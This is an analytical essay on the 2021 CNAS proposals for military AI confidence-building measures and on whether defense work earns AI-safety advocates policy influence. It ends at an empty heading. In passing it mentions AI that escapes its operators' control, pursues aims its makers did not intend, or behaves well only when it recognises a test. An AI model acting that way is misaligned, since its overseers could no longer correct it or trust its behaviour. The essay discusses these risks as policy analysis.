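# Military AI confidence-building measures as a route into AI safety policy

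## What the 2021 CNAS report proposes

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and keep a war from starting by accident. Most work through transparency, notification or monitoring. One side tells the other what its forces are about to do, or lets the other side observe them. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice during the Cold War, and several scholars have recently proposed extending it to military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

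One of the fullest versions of that proposal is *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre ran CNAS's technology program and had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted US policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania.

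Some people worry about catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI, through misuse or loss of human control, causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. Some of them argue that near-term military work of this kind gives the people who do it knowledge and standing that later help broader AI safety policy (the credibility argument). Critics answer that the skills do not carry over, or that the work makes dangerous uses of AI look acceptable. To judge this dispute, one first has to know what Horowitz and Scharre propose.

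### Short of arms control

The two authors take their list of what CBMs can do from Marie-France Desjardins's *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996). It has four categories:

- information-sharing and communication, such as a hotline
- inspections and observers
- "rules of the road" for military operations, such as how close one warship may pass to another
- limits on military readiness and operations

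Unlike most CBMs, arms control agreements require states to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. Horowitz and Scharre leave arms control for AI outside their scope, though they call it worth exploring. Horowitz was blunter at a panel two months later, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). He doubted that formal arms control could work for a general-purpose technology, since nobody had arms control for electricity, but thought states could still "buy down risk."

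### The Cold War models and the later record

The first model is the hotline. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted their leaders to be able to reach each other quickly, and in June 1963 they signed a memorandum setting up a direct link. Each government was responsible for its own end of the line and for getting messages promptly to its head of government. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States used the link during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The link was used again in the 1973 war.

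The second model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed in May 1972. In the late 1960s their vessels had bumped one another at sea, and ships and planes of both sides had made threatening movements. According to FAS, each side promises not to simulate attacks on the other's ships, to keep its surveillance vessels at a safe distance, and generally to give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger navigation. Naval attachés pass on reports of incidents, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

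The annual meeting was a large part of what made the IncSea agreement work. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) describes a dispute in April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The USS Harlan County was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy complained of a string of violations around the ship. The Navy's chief considered postponing that year's review, but a legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the delegation went to Moscow. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped." The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was not a neutral judge of his own navy's arrangement, but his account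 is easier to believe because both sides gave something up.

Horowitz and Scharre concede that CBMs outside the Cold War setting have had mixed effects. China and India had several covering their disputed border but still fought there in 2020. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably kept the death toll lower, since both sides generally kept to earlier promises and avoided firearms. The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998 and rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, but incidents continued. Talks under the 1998 agreement stopped in 2022, as the South China Morning Post reported, and later resumed. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted the latest round in Honolulu in May 2026, where the two sides reviewed how well they had followed the 2014 rules, according to the Chinese navy's account in The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on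 air and maritime safety*.

Other scholars are harsher. Desjardins, the source of the four categories, argues that enthusiasts have oversold CBMs, which take as much painstaking negotiation as the alternatives and can fail just as easily. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024), a journal article on the Cold War measures covering military exercises in Europe, finds little sign that they gave either side confidence in the other's benign intent. The term "confidence-building" is therefore a bit misleading. The best evidence supports narrow rules combined with a permanent forum for complaints, and the 1972 agreement seems to have worked without much trust. Horowitz had accepted part of this criticism before the CNAS report came out. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney judged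 that CBMs modeled on those of the Cold War would probably fail today unless states adapted them.

### Three groups of risk

Horowitz and Scharre begin with how AI could raise the risk of accidental war by changing the character of war, even if every system worked perfectly. The main change is speed. Chinese writers have described a battlefield "singularity" and American writers "hyperwar," a point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. A military that would rather keep humans in charge might hand decisions to machines because it fears that its rival already has. A minor accident could then escalate before anyone had time to intervene. AI could also make a rival's strength harder to judge, since more of that strength would depend on software. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that AI could instead make military power easier to assess by improving intelligence analysis.

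The second group comes from the limits of machine learning, the technique of training software on data instead of writing explicit rules. Such systems can do well in a laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change, and for rare events such as a nuclear attack there is little real data to train on. Competition makes this worse, because militaries that each fear the other will field a system first may cut short test and evaluation, the checks that a system works as intended before it is fielded. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety, and think the phrase fits better than "arms race," given how modest military spending on AI was when they wrote. They also point out that a human officer can act on an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," but the AI systems of 2021 could not. Current language models handle broad instructions far better,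 though how software behaves in situations its makers did not foresee remains more of a concern.

The last group concerns particular missions, above all nuclear operations and early warning. The report warns of automation bias, people's habit of trusting a machine's output over their own judgment. Early-warning systems produced false alarms long before AI. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of an American missile attack was false. An officer who trusted the software more might have passed the warning on.

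### Talk, principles and testing

The broadest proposals are for states to publish principles and talk to each other. A government can promote norms by publishing its own principles, as the Pentagon did in 2020 when it required that its AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Other states learn something from such a document, and officials who want more caution can cite it in internal arguments. But if the government's conduct plainly contradicts its principles, it damages its credibility and the norm. Track II dialogues, in which experts from different countries meet without representing their governments, carry little risk because they commit nobody to anything, but this also limits what they can achieve. Direct talks between militaries allow private, quick exchanges with less pressure to look tough in public. But when trust is lowest and states need these talks,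 they are hardest to hold.

A written code of conduct could signal shared understanding even without legal force. Horowitz and Scharre see more ways for this measure to go wrong. A vague code might weaken support for anything more specific. Disagreements over details might end the talks or lead countries to start rival ones, which is roughly what happened with rules for cyberspace. A state that held back because it trusted the code would also be vulnerable if others cheated. This is a particular worry for democracies because they tend to comply with what they sign.

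Four further measures aim to reduce the risk of accidents. Leaders could say publicly that testing matters, at the small risk of discouraging experiments. States could publish how their testing process works without publishing results, much as the US military promotes legal reviews of new weapons but keeps the reviews private. They could agree on international testing standards, which would be unenforceable but would give like-minded states something to converge on. They could also share civilian research on AI safety, in the spirit of the joint Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975.

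If the last three of these succeed, they can also make a rival's weapons more effective. Suppose a rival's target-recognition software makes a serious error once in twenty uses, and better testing, learned partly from American publications, cuts that to once in a thousand. The software is now much less likely to start a fight that no leader chose during a tense week at sea, but it is also a better weapon in a war that a leader did choose. Horowitz and Scharre do not resolve this dilemma. They say a state would have to weigh the danger of a rival's reliable AI against the danger of its unreliable AI. That judgment depends largely on whether the state fears accidental or deliberate war more. They also suggest sharing only general information about process, or limiting the scope of joint research. This helps, but sharing less also limits how much a state can improve the other side's safety.

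At the CNAS panel, Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited a hopeful precedent in permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone without authorization from using a nuclear weapon. By her account, the United States gave the technology to the Soviets because a rogue Soviet officer with a working bomb was bad for everyone. These locks make a weapon safer without making it more powerful, whereas better testing of a machine-learning system tends to make it both safer and more effective.

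### Two vessels in disputed waters

The measures for autonomous systems are easiest to judge against a hypothetical case in which two states, A and B, claim the same reef. Each keeps an armed, uncrewed, self-steering patrol boat there. Jamming has cut the link between A's boat and its headquarters, and A's boat suddenly swings toward B's. The software may have misread its surroundings, or a commander may have programmed it to intimidate. Officers in B can see only the turn, and they have a few minutes to respond.

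Horowitz and Scharre propose an international autonomous incidents agreement, which would borrow from the 1972 accord and from prize law, the old rules for how warships and privateers treated other ships in wartime. Captains far from home acted on their own judgment, so states needed rules that worked without supervision. Under such an agreement, A might have told B in advance that the boat was coming, and both boats would have followed set rules for close encounters. B cannot inspect A's code, but it can watch whether A's boat follows the rules. They count this as an advantage over arms control, where hidden software makes compliance hard to verify. If the boat broke a rule, B still might not know whether the cause was a fault or an order, since the two can look the same from outside. States also keep such rules only while they gain by doing so. In the First World War, submarines could not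 obey prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

A direct line between the two militaries would let A's officers explain that the turn was a malfunction. B would have to decide whether to believe them, and the call would not stop the boat, because A has lost contact with it. Horowitz and Scharre raise the same problem about ceasefires, in which leaders may agree to stop fighting while machines they cannot recall keep fighting.

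Marking the boats with lights, paint or a radio signal could show B that software was in control, making an innocent fault more plausible. But A chooses the signal and could lie. "Level of autonomy" is also unclear for a system that switches between modes, and even trained operators have misread their own automation. The report warns that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be more dangerous than no signal.

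A could also declare unilaterally that its boats will fire only when fired upon. If B did the same, neither should fire first, provided that each boat can tell an attack from a collision. Declaring the reef off-limits to autonomous systems would have prevented the encounter, but a state that agrees to keep its forces away may seem to weaken its claim. According to the report, off-limits areas are therefore likely to work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart. Better testing would have made a faulty turn less likely, though B would have no way of knowing that at the time. Principles and Track II meetings would not help in the few minutes of the encounter, but they might help years earlier by getting A and B to accept any of the other measures.

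### Nuclear weapons

Two measures apply to nuclear forces. One is an agreement among nuclear powers that a human must make every launch decision, which would rule out a "dead hand," a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The agreement would make a malfunction less likely to start a nuclear war. But a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might feel safer with automatic retaliation, and without it might feel more pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. According to the report, cheating would do little harm because most states would sign only if they already followed the rule. For the same reason, the agreement would change little in the short run, except perhaps by setting an expectation for newer nuclear powers.

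The other measure would ban nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed platforms, such as submarines and bombers. Missiles would be exempt because they fly only one way. A crew on board is one more check against hacked or faulty software. But an uncrewed submarine could hide at sea for very long periods, which might appeal to a state unsure that its forces would survive a first strike. As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, nobody had deployed such a platform, though Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. They thought states would find it easier to give up a weapon that none of them yet had. At the panel, Scharre treated a pledge of human control as the bare minimum. If rivals would not even say publicly that machines should not make launch decisions, he did not see how they would agree on anything harder.

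### Horowitz's view in 2026

Five years later, Horowitz (2026) makes a narrower case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. He still calls CBMs a productive way forward and notes that governments have begun to adopt some, but he discusses only two new agreements in any detail, one on human control of nuclear launch and one on incidents involving autonomous systems. He now says that the 1972 accord reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly." An incidents agreement for autonomous systems would work best in peacetime, and some doubt would always remain because an outside observer cannot directly see how autonomous a system is.

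Horowitz's main argument makes the nuclear pledge look harder to extend. States that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have little reason to take risks with AI, while states that lack this confidence have more. The less confident states may be the least willing to sign, yet the pledge would most need to change their behavior. The dilemma about testing also remains. Horowitz expects the United States, worried about being overtaken by China, to be wary of any measure that might make a rival's AI more reliable and so more effective. He suggests that modern equivalents of permissive action links might be the easiest measures, but how they could work technically "remains unclear." He also grants that there is not yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

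### Two senses of "safety"

Horowitz and Scharre call their measures "preliminary concepts for future research, discussion, and examination" and say they are not advocating any of them in particular. CNAS takes no institutional position on policy. Horowitz and Scharre also do not argue that work on military AI will earn anyone a hearing on catastrophic AI risk, so the report can support that credibility argument only as an example of such work.

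In the 2021 CNAS report, "AI safety" means making military systems reliable, secure and controllable. The typical failure is a system that breaks under unfamiliar conditions, and the typical remedy is more testing. Catastrophic AI risk is a different problem, because a highly capable system could pass every reliability test and still be dangerous if someone uses it to do enormous harm, or if it pursues aims that its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Better performance usually counts as progress on military AI safety, whereas people who worry about loss of control think greater capability can be the source of the danger.

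The two overlap in places. Both need ways to test systems that nobody fully understands, and a nuclear war started by a software error would be a catastrophe by any definition. But the report doesn't discuss controlling an AI system more capable than its operators, and Horowitz's 2026 article explicitly covers only algorithms built for specific tasks, not artificial general intelligence. Scharre said at the CNAS panel that he consistently saw a disconnect between machine-learning specialists and defense people when safety came up. From the Pentagon side, he heard more about hacking than about whether the systems were safe, and senior leaders mostly said to go faster.

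## The argument that military AI work earns a hearing for AI safety, and the objections

The credibility argument is a prediction that a career will follow four steps, all of which have to hold. Someone whose main concern is catastrophic AI risk spends several years on military AI, perhaps drafting CBMs like those in the CNAS report. She learns how defense institutions make decisions, and people there come to trust her. She keeps her original aim. Then a decision comes up that bears on catastrophic risk, such as whether to seek a deal with China on limits to AI training, and she is close enough to affect it.

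The closest thing to a published statement of this argument is *AI safety in national security*, a late-2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers aimed at large global problems. The review argues that some of the most dangerous uses of AI are in national security, that US defense spending influences what AI companies build, and that few people in the field know the full range of risks from advanced AI. Someone who does could therefore be well placed to reduce them. But the review is about jobs inside the national security establishment, whereas think tanks and universities produce much of the writing on CBMs. The credibility argument also depends on a reputation earned on one problem carrying over to another, which 80,000 Hours does not claim.

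Other sources support single steps of the argument. Two AI safety organizations have advertised for people with defense standing. Palisade Research's *National Security Expert* post is for someone who can explain to national security experts the danger of AI agents permanently disempowering humanity. Apollo Research's *US/National Security Specialist* post requires a previous security clearance and at least six years of work, three of them in US intelligence or defense. It pays $150,000 to $240,000 a year. These employers are evidently willing to pay for such standing, but their advertisements don't show whether anyone they hired went on to change a decision. Several years of writing about CBMs at a think tank would also not meet Apollo's requirements.

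The idea that officials need better advice also has some support. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a survey of national security practitioners, starts from the premise that what decision-makers believe about AI matters as much as what AI can do. Officials who misjudge it may rely on it too much in one area and dismiss it in another. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, was a partner in the survey, according to *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey Findings* (Verman and Karlen, 2026). But officials may not accept correction from someone who came out of AI safety. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes two communities that have a great deal in common but are fighting over who gets to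 decide whether AI is safe.

The least developed part of the published case is whether people who enter military AI work to promote AI safety will keep that goal. 80,000 Hours warns that they may not work with anyone else whose main motive is AI safety. Years among colleagues with other priorities could easily change their own priorities.

### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

Some campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons make a related argument, about precedent. They see these weapons as an early test for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost all cognitive tasks better than people can. They list seven parallels:

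- Competitors are likely to race, and the race is dangerous.
- Militaries will certainly be involved with the weapons and may be involved with AGI.
- National governments will certainly be involved with the weapons and probably with AGI.
- Both encourage secrecy, and some knowledge about each is risky to share.
- It is hard to say who is responsible for what the machine does.
- The machine may be unpredictable or escape its operators' control.
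- Early versions are dangerous because they work badly, and later ones because they work well.

The last parallel is the most useful because it connects the two senses of "safety." People discussing an autonomous weapon can start with its reliability and move on to the problems posed by its capabilities without changing the subject.

The campaigners also have a political reason for working on military AI. Civilian bodies that work on AI rules, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the questions of national power that would dominate a race for AGI. Autonomous weapons are unpopular with the public and with most AI researchers, so the campaigners see an unusually good chance for rival militaries to practice cooperating. Skeptics expect that chance to shrink as the weapons become more useful. They also question whether the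 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines has taught anyone anything about AGI. The campaigners think the Biological Weapons Convention is a better comparison, and add that an agreement on something militaries don't care about would prove little.

That last point is fair, but it counts against CBMs too. States can adopt many CBMs without giving up anything they want, and Horowitz and Scharre expected most signatories of a nuclear pledge to be states that already followed it. An agreement to hold back AGI would require much more of them. The campaigners want to ban some weapons outright and doubt that lesser measures would do much. They are arguing for arms control, so people who work on CBMs can use only part of their argument.

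### What carries over to misaligned AI

Keeping two navies from an accidental clash teaches very little about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Someone who drafts an incidents agreement learns why a jammed patrol boat might look hostile, but not how to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test. Even when defense specialists ask about dangers from AI itself, they may not mean misalignment. Kelly (2025), in *National Security & Defense*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, asked whether AI could become a national security threat in its own right. One danger he described, that people would rely on AI too much and lose some of their capacity to reason, is closer to automation bias than to misalignment.

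The objection is right about technical knowledge, but knowledge of institutions and of the other side may carry over. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China and Taiwan on President Biden's National Security Council, told 80,000 Hours that Chinese warnings about loss of control refer to losing political control as well as control of AI systems. An American negotiator who missed this might think the two governments agreed when they only partly did. Gewirtz would start where self-interest leads both countries to act in parallel and build from there, which is close to the reasoning behind CBMs.

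80,000 Hours makes a similar point about computer security in a separate review, *AI security*: a security expert can learn about AI much more easily than an AI specialist can become good at security. If defense policy is similar, experience in it is harder to acquire than knowledge of AI. But computer security is a technical craft with its own methods, so the comparison may not hold for diplomacy.

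Verifying a deal to pause AI training would take more than defense experience, because each side would need to check what the other's chips were computing. Tom Milton, whose company Amodo Design builds prototype tools for this, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers in the world work on the problem. His company's pilot reruns a cluster's work on a separate server and checks that the agreed model accounts for all of the cluster's network traffic. The 1972 naval agreement needed no such tools, since a captain could see how the other ship behaved. Someone with ten years of CBM work might know what a general would let inspectors see, but would still need engineers to check the computing.

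### Which part of government

Governments also may not be the leading actors. A state can buy AI weapons from contractors without becoming expert in AI. Outside war, states compete mainly through their economies, which gives them a reason to support their own AI companies instead of building the technology themselves. If they do that, companies will make most of the important decisions, and someone who has spent her career around the Pentagon will be poorly placed to influence them.

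The usual reply is that governments get involved once a threat becomes serious, and that only they can pass binding rules, sign treaties or spend at the scale of a war effort. But companies still make some important decisions themselves. For example, 80,000 Hours recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced that it was delaying the release of its newest model.

Even when the government does act, credibility with defense officials may not bring influence over the decision. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks US AI regulation will probably be handled by CAISI, a small government body with a budget of about $15 million a year. Defense officials have more say over which systems the military buys and how it uses them. The credibility argument is strongest for those decisions, such as what role AI should have in nuclear command, and weaker for rules on how companies train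 their models.

### Bogosian's case against a campaign

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued in 2017 that people worried about AI should not campaign against autonomous weapons. He saw nothing uniquely wrong with a machine that kills. Soldiers mostly follow memorized rules, he wrote, and an artillery strike involves so many people that nobody deliberates about whether it is moral.

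He also questioned whether robots would make war deadlier by making it easier for governments to start. He built a model in which half of those killed in war are civilians. In it, robots raise total casualties only if governments treat the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of a war's total cost. He thought robots could raise or lower casualties, which is a reasonable reading of a model this simple. He judged that arms control tends to work only for weapons that states don't consider vital.

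Most of this leaves CBMs alone, since they do not ban weapons. Bogosian's conclusion even supports the credibility argument. He wanted people concerned about AI to take part in military testing and to lobby for safety standards that could spread to civilian systems. (He disclosed that he had just begun work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office.)

Bogosian expected militaries to let machines make battlefield decisions only once the machines were at least as good as people at avoiding errors. He also thought a government could accept compensation for a lost machine more easily than for a dead soldier. If he is right on both counts, escalation is less likely and a CBM such as an incidents agreement is less necessary. His point about compensation is good, but his point about errors assumes that militaries will wait until the machines are ready. Horowitz and Scharre wrote about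 a "race to the bottom" because they feared militaries would not wait.

### Legitimacy and lower thresholds

Bogosian expected machines built to kill to face the strictest safety requirements. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that people who talk about AI safety are helping to weaken those requirements. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

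The argument starts from the idea of a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped establish the use of such thresholds during the Cold War. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. One common scale rates safety functions by how often they fail when needed, from 1 to 10 percent of the time at the least reliable level to at most 0.01 percent at the most reliable.

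According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and "AI safety" organizations still use these terms but have stripped them of their meaning. A company's "safety case" may claim that a model will not try to undermine its overseers, without quantifying the claim or defining "undermine." An official who recognizes the term may then approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety." Khlaaf and West also criticize Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to determine how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defense. They say it examined the models' general capabilities, neglected established safety methods, and ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation.

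Khlaaf and West do not discuss CBMs, and some of their criticism does not apply to the CNAS report, because Horowitz and Scharre wanted more test and evaluation and thought "arms race" was a poor description of military AI. Khlaaf and West also dismiss existential risk from AI as speculative, but a reader who takes that risk seriously can still accept their complaint about missing thresholds.

Among the CNAS measures, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states publish how they test military AI but keep the results private. In an earlier statement, the AI Now Institute objected that corporate secrecy and military classification together prevent independent checks, and it called for a moratorium on military AI until rigorous evidence exists. Publishing the process alone would not meet that objection, and it could make matters worse by making an untested system seem credible. The same statement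 criticized the AI safety debate for ignoring military uses altogether. AI Now wants safety-minded people to hold military AI to the standards of safety engineering, not to stay away from it.

80,000 Hours accepts part of this criticism, listing lending legitimacy to dangerous AI deployments among the harms a person in these jobs could do. It answers that insiders can push for or against particular safety features. That answer is good for someone who can name a decision she changed, but much weaker for someone still waiting for her chance, because an office can advertise its safety expert from the day she arrives, while most of the benefit comes later, if at all.

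### Slow careers and short timelines

80,000 Hours also warns that entry into national security work is slow and much of it is classified. Most government roles require US citizenship, and many require a clearance. Apollo's requirement of six years' experience gives a rough idea of the pace, since a graduate who started work in January 2027 would not meet it until January 2033.

A newcomer to military AI work may earn a hearing too late to influence AI safety. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at more than half. It also reports that many technical staff at AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, think it may be possible to hand AI research over entirely to AI systems as early as 2027, and otherwise in 2028 or 2029. If they are right, the most important decisions could come before the newcomer has any standing. Secrecy makes this worse, because she can't easily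 tell outside colleagues what she has learned, and they can't easily check whether she still has the same aim.

Work on CBMs avoids some of these problems. A think-tank report is public, and its author needs no clearance to write it or to join a Track II dialogue. But the work also gives her less access to decision-makers.

A newcomer would struggle to compete with a mid-career officer or diplomat who already has standing and only needs to learn about AI. Palisade is trying to hire such a person with its advertisement. Short timelines therefore favor recruiting insiders over sending in newcomers, and they make the credibility argument weakest for students and recent graduates, who are the most likely to be choosing a career.

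### Putting numbers on the chain

Some invented numbers make the structure of the argument easier to see. Suppose the person has a 0.5 chance of learning how defense institutions decide. If she does, she has a 0.5 chance of becoming trusted, then a 0.5 chance of still holding her aim, and then a 0.2 chance of being in position when an important decision comes. The chance that all four happen is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.025, or 2.5 percent.

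Timing matters most here because being in position is the least likely step. Adding ten percentage points to its probability raises the result to 3.75 percent, while adding the same amount to any other step raises it only to 3 percent. If short timelines cut the chance of being in position to 10 percent, the result falls to 1.25 percent.

Each estimate must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, which is easy to get wrong. For example, of 100 people who have learned how the institutions work, 50 might become trusted and 50 might keep their aim. If the two were unrelated, about 25 people would do both. But colleagues may trust people more readily once they stop pressing an unusual concern. If only 15 do both, the final figure drops from 2.5 to 1.5 percent.

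Failing at one step of the chain need not waste all the work, because a person who never becomes trusted might still write a proposal that an official picks up years later. Wiblin argues that what governments do after a shock will depend on the ideas already available.

Whether a 2.5 percent chance is good depends on what she would otherwise do. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI governance at the funder Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that most of the institutions needed for advanced AI do not exist yet, and that money is available for many of them but people are not. Suppose helping to build one of these institutions would give her a 5 percent chance of being in position for an important decision. The military route would then be better only if she could do more than twice as much good once in position. That is plausible for a decision about nuclear command, where few others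 in the room may share her concern, but less so for a decision about how companies train AI, where other people are already making the case.

She also has to subtract the harm. Suppose her presence has a 10 percent chance of helping a dangerous system win approval. That is four times the chance of the benefit, so on average the route does more harm than good if the harm would be more than a quarter as large as the benefit.

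The real numbers cannot be estimated by argument alone. Estimating them would take records of people who entered this work with catastrophic risk in mind, including those who lost interest or never gained influence, who are much harder to find than those who rose. Measuring the harm is even harder, because it requires working out what a military would have approved without these people.

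## The careers and institutions behind the claim

Scharre and Horowitz both wrote about confidence-building measures and have since worked on AGI, so they are the obvious first cases to check. But both were established in defense circles long before January 2021, and nothing in their official biographies suggests that either took up military AI out of worry about catastrophic risk.

### Standing that came first

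Scharre served in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion as an infantryman, sniper and reconnaissance team leader, with several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He told TIME that in Iraq in 2007 he expected a technician in a heavy suit to deal with a roadside bomb, but a small robot came instead. He later worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense under Presidents Bush and Obama, where he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons.

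The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human "in the loop," according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The directive defines an autonomous weapon and requires senior officials to review any proposal within the department to develop one, unless an exemption applies. At the March 2021 panel, whose transcript CNAS published, Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute said that the directive had drawn a lot of criticism abroad but that publishing it was an important transparency measure. In her view, Scharre had helped produce something like a CBM more than eight years before he and Horowitz wrote a report about CBMs.

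Horowitz had worked on force development in the Pentagon's policy office, according to his official biography, the U.S. Department of War's *Michael C. Horowitz*. Both men had also advised the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up. Its final report, published in the week of the panel, recommended a public American pledge that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, talks on AI with Russia and China, and work on testing standards. Horowitz was "very pleased" to find some of the CNAS recommendations in the report, though he said the commission had drawn on its own research. This is good evidence that ideas about CBMs reached policymakers quickly. But the two were already consultants while the commission was drafting, so they did not need the CNAS report to gain access to the commission.

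### Reviewers and funders

People who work on AI risk were involved from the start. In the report's acknowledgments, CNAS thanks three reviewers: Lora Saalman, Helen Toner and Luke Muehlhauser, the grantmaker whom 80,000 Hours later interviewed. Three months before publication, Muehlhauser's employer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had made a grant for Scharre's work on AI and security. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* lists the amount as $116,744, names Muehlhauser as the investigator and files the grant under "potential risks from advanced AI." A different funder, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, supported the project behind the report.

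The report also drew on workshops in Washington, at Oxford, at Stanford and online in 2019 and 2020. Both universities had researchers working on AI risk, but CNAS's note on the workshops lists no hosts or participants, so the locations are only weak evidence that those researchers took part. Toner's involvement is clearer, because Scharre said at the panel that she had contributed a lot in earlier discussions and workshops.

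Toner told the panel that she worried large militaries would develop weapons, such as autonomous drones, that mostly helped smaller actors. She also worried that armies would feel they had to match the speed of a rival's machines before the technology was secure or robust. She wanted direct talks between militaries and called the nuclear pledge a "complete no brainer". She thought such promises were worth having even before anyone could verify them. She said future verification tools might work like a sniffer dog, which lets a border agent check a suitcase without opening it.

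She called it an "open secret" that machine-learning systems that did well at recommending films did terribly where mistakes mattered. Her most pointed question was why the United States didn't say this plainly to Russia and China. Horowitz replied that the Pentagon understood the problem better than people thought, and pointed to the unsafe systems it had not deployed.

Toner's case was mostly about reliability, so a defense audience could accept it without any view on loss of control. Her presence also complicates the credibility argument, because a funder can apparently create a platform in Washington without waiting for individuals to earn one through years of military work. Open Philanthropy had put $55 million into launching her institute, CSET, according to a copy of the grant page on Granted AI.

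### Horowitz at the Pentagon

In April 2022, fifteen months after the CNAS report, Horowitz took leave from the University of Pennsylvania to lead a new Pentagon office for emerging capabilities. Perry World House (2022), the Penn institute he directed, said the office's subject had long been a major part of its work. His academic specialty may have mattered more to the appointment than his work on CBMs. His 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* was about how well militaries put new technology to use, and the new office was supposed to help the Pentagon do that faster.

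One of Horowitz's tasks was to revise Directive 3000.09. In a January 2024 CSIS interview, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, he explained that outsiders had suspected the Pentagon of "building killer robots in the basement," while some insiders thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. The revised directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on January 25, 2023. Horowitz stressed that it does not prohibit any system. Unless a weapon is exempt, several undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before development and again before fielding.

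He told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. So someone who co-wrote the CNAS report did end up in charge of the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, and he used the position partly to make clear to hesitant colleagues that such weapons were allowed. The extra review guards against unreliable weapons but has little to do with AI that escapes human control.

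Horowitz later became the first deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, and left in August 2024. In *Perry World House Q&A*, Horowitz (2024) listed the Replicator initiative, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose, among his proudest achievements. He had said in the CSIS interview that the deadline was 18 to 24 months. Someone who joined that office to restrain dangerous uses of AI would have spent much of their time helping the military adopt AI faster.

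Horowitz also listed the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI. The University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement* names him as the declaration's author, though he stressed that everything at the Pentagon was teamwork. He said one inspiration was an article he had written with "a Perry World House research fellow and Penn alum" after a workshop there. He didn't name the article, but the description doesn't fit the CNAS report, because his co-author on that report, Scharre, earned his degrees elsewhere. This is still the best-documented case of academic work on military AI turning into policy, and that policy was also about military AI.

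Horowitz had left government by the time he helped edit Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with the research organization RAND. Some contributors argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and propose alternatives, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Editing the collection shows that Horowitz is interested in AGI, but not that he shares others' fears of catastrophe.

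### How CNAS came to work on catastrophic risk

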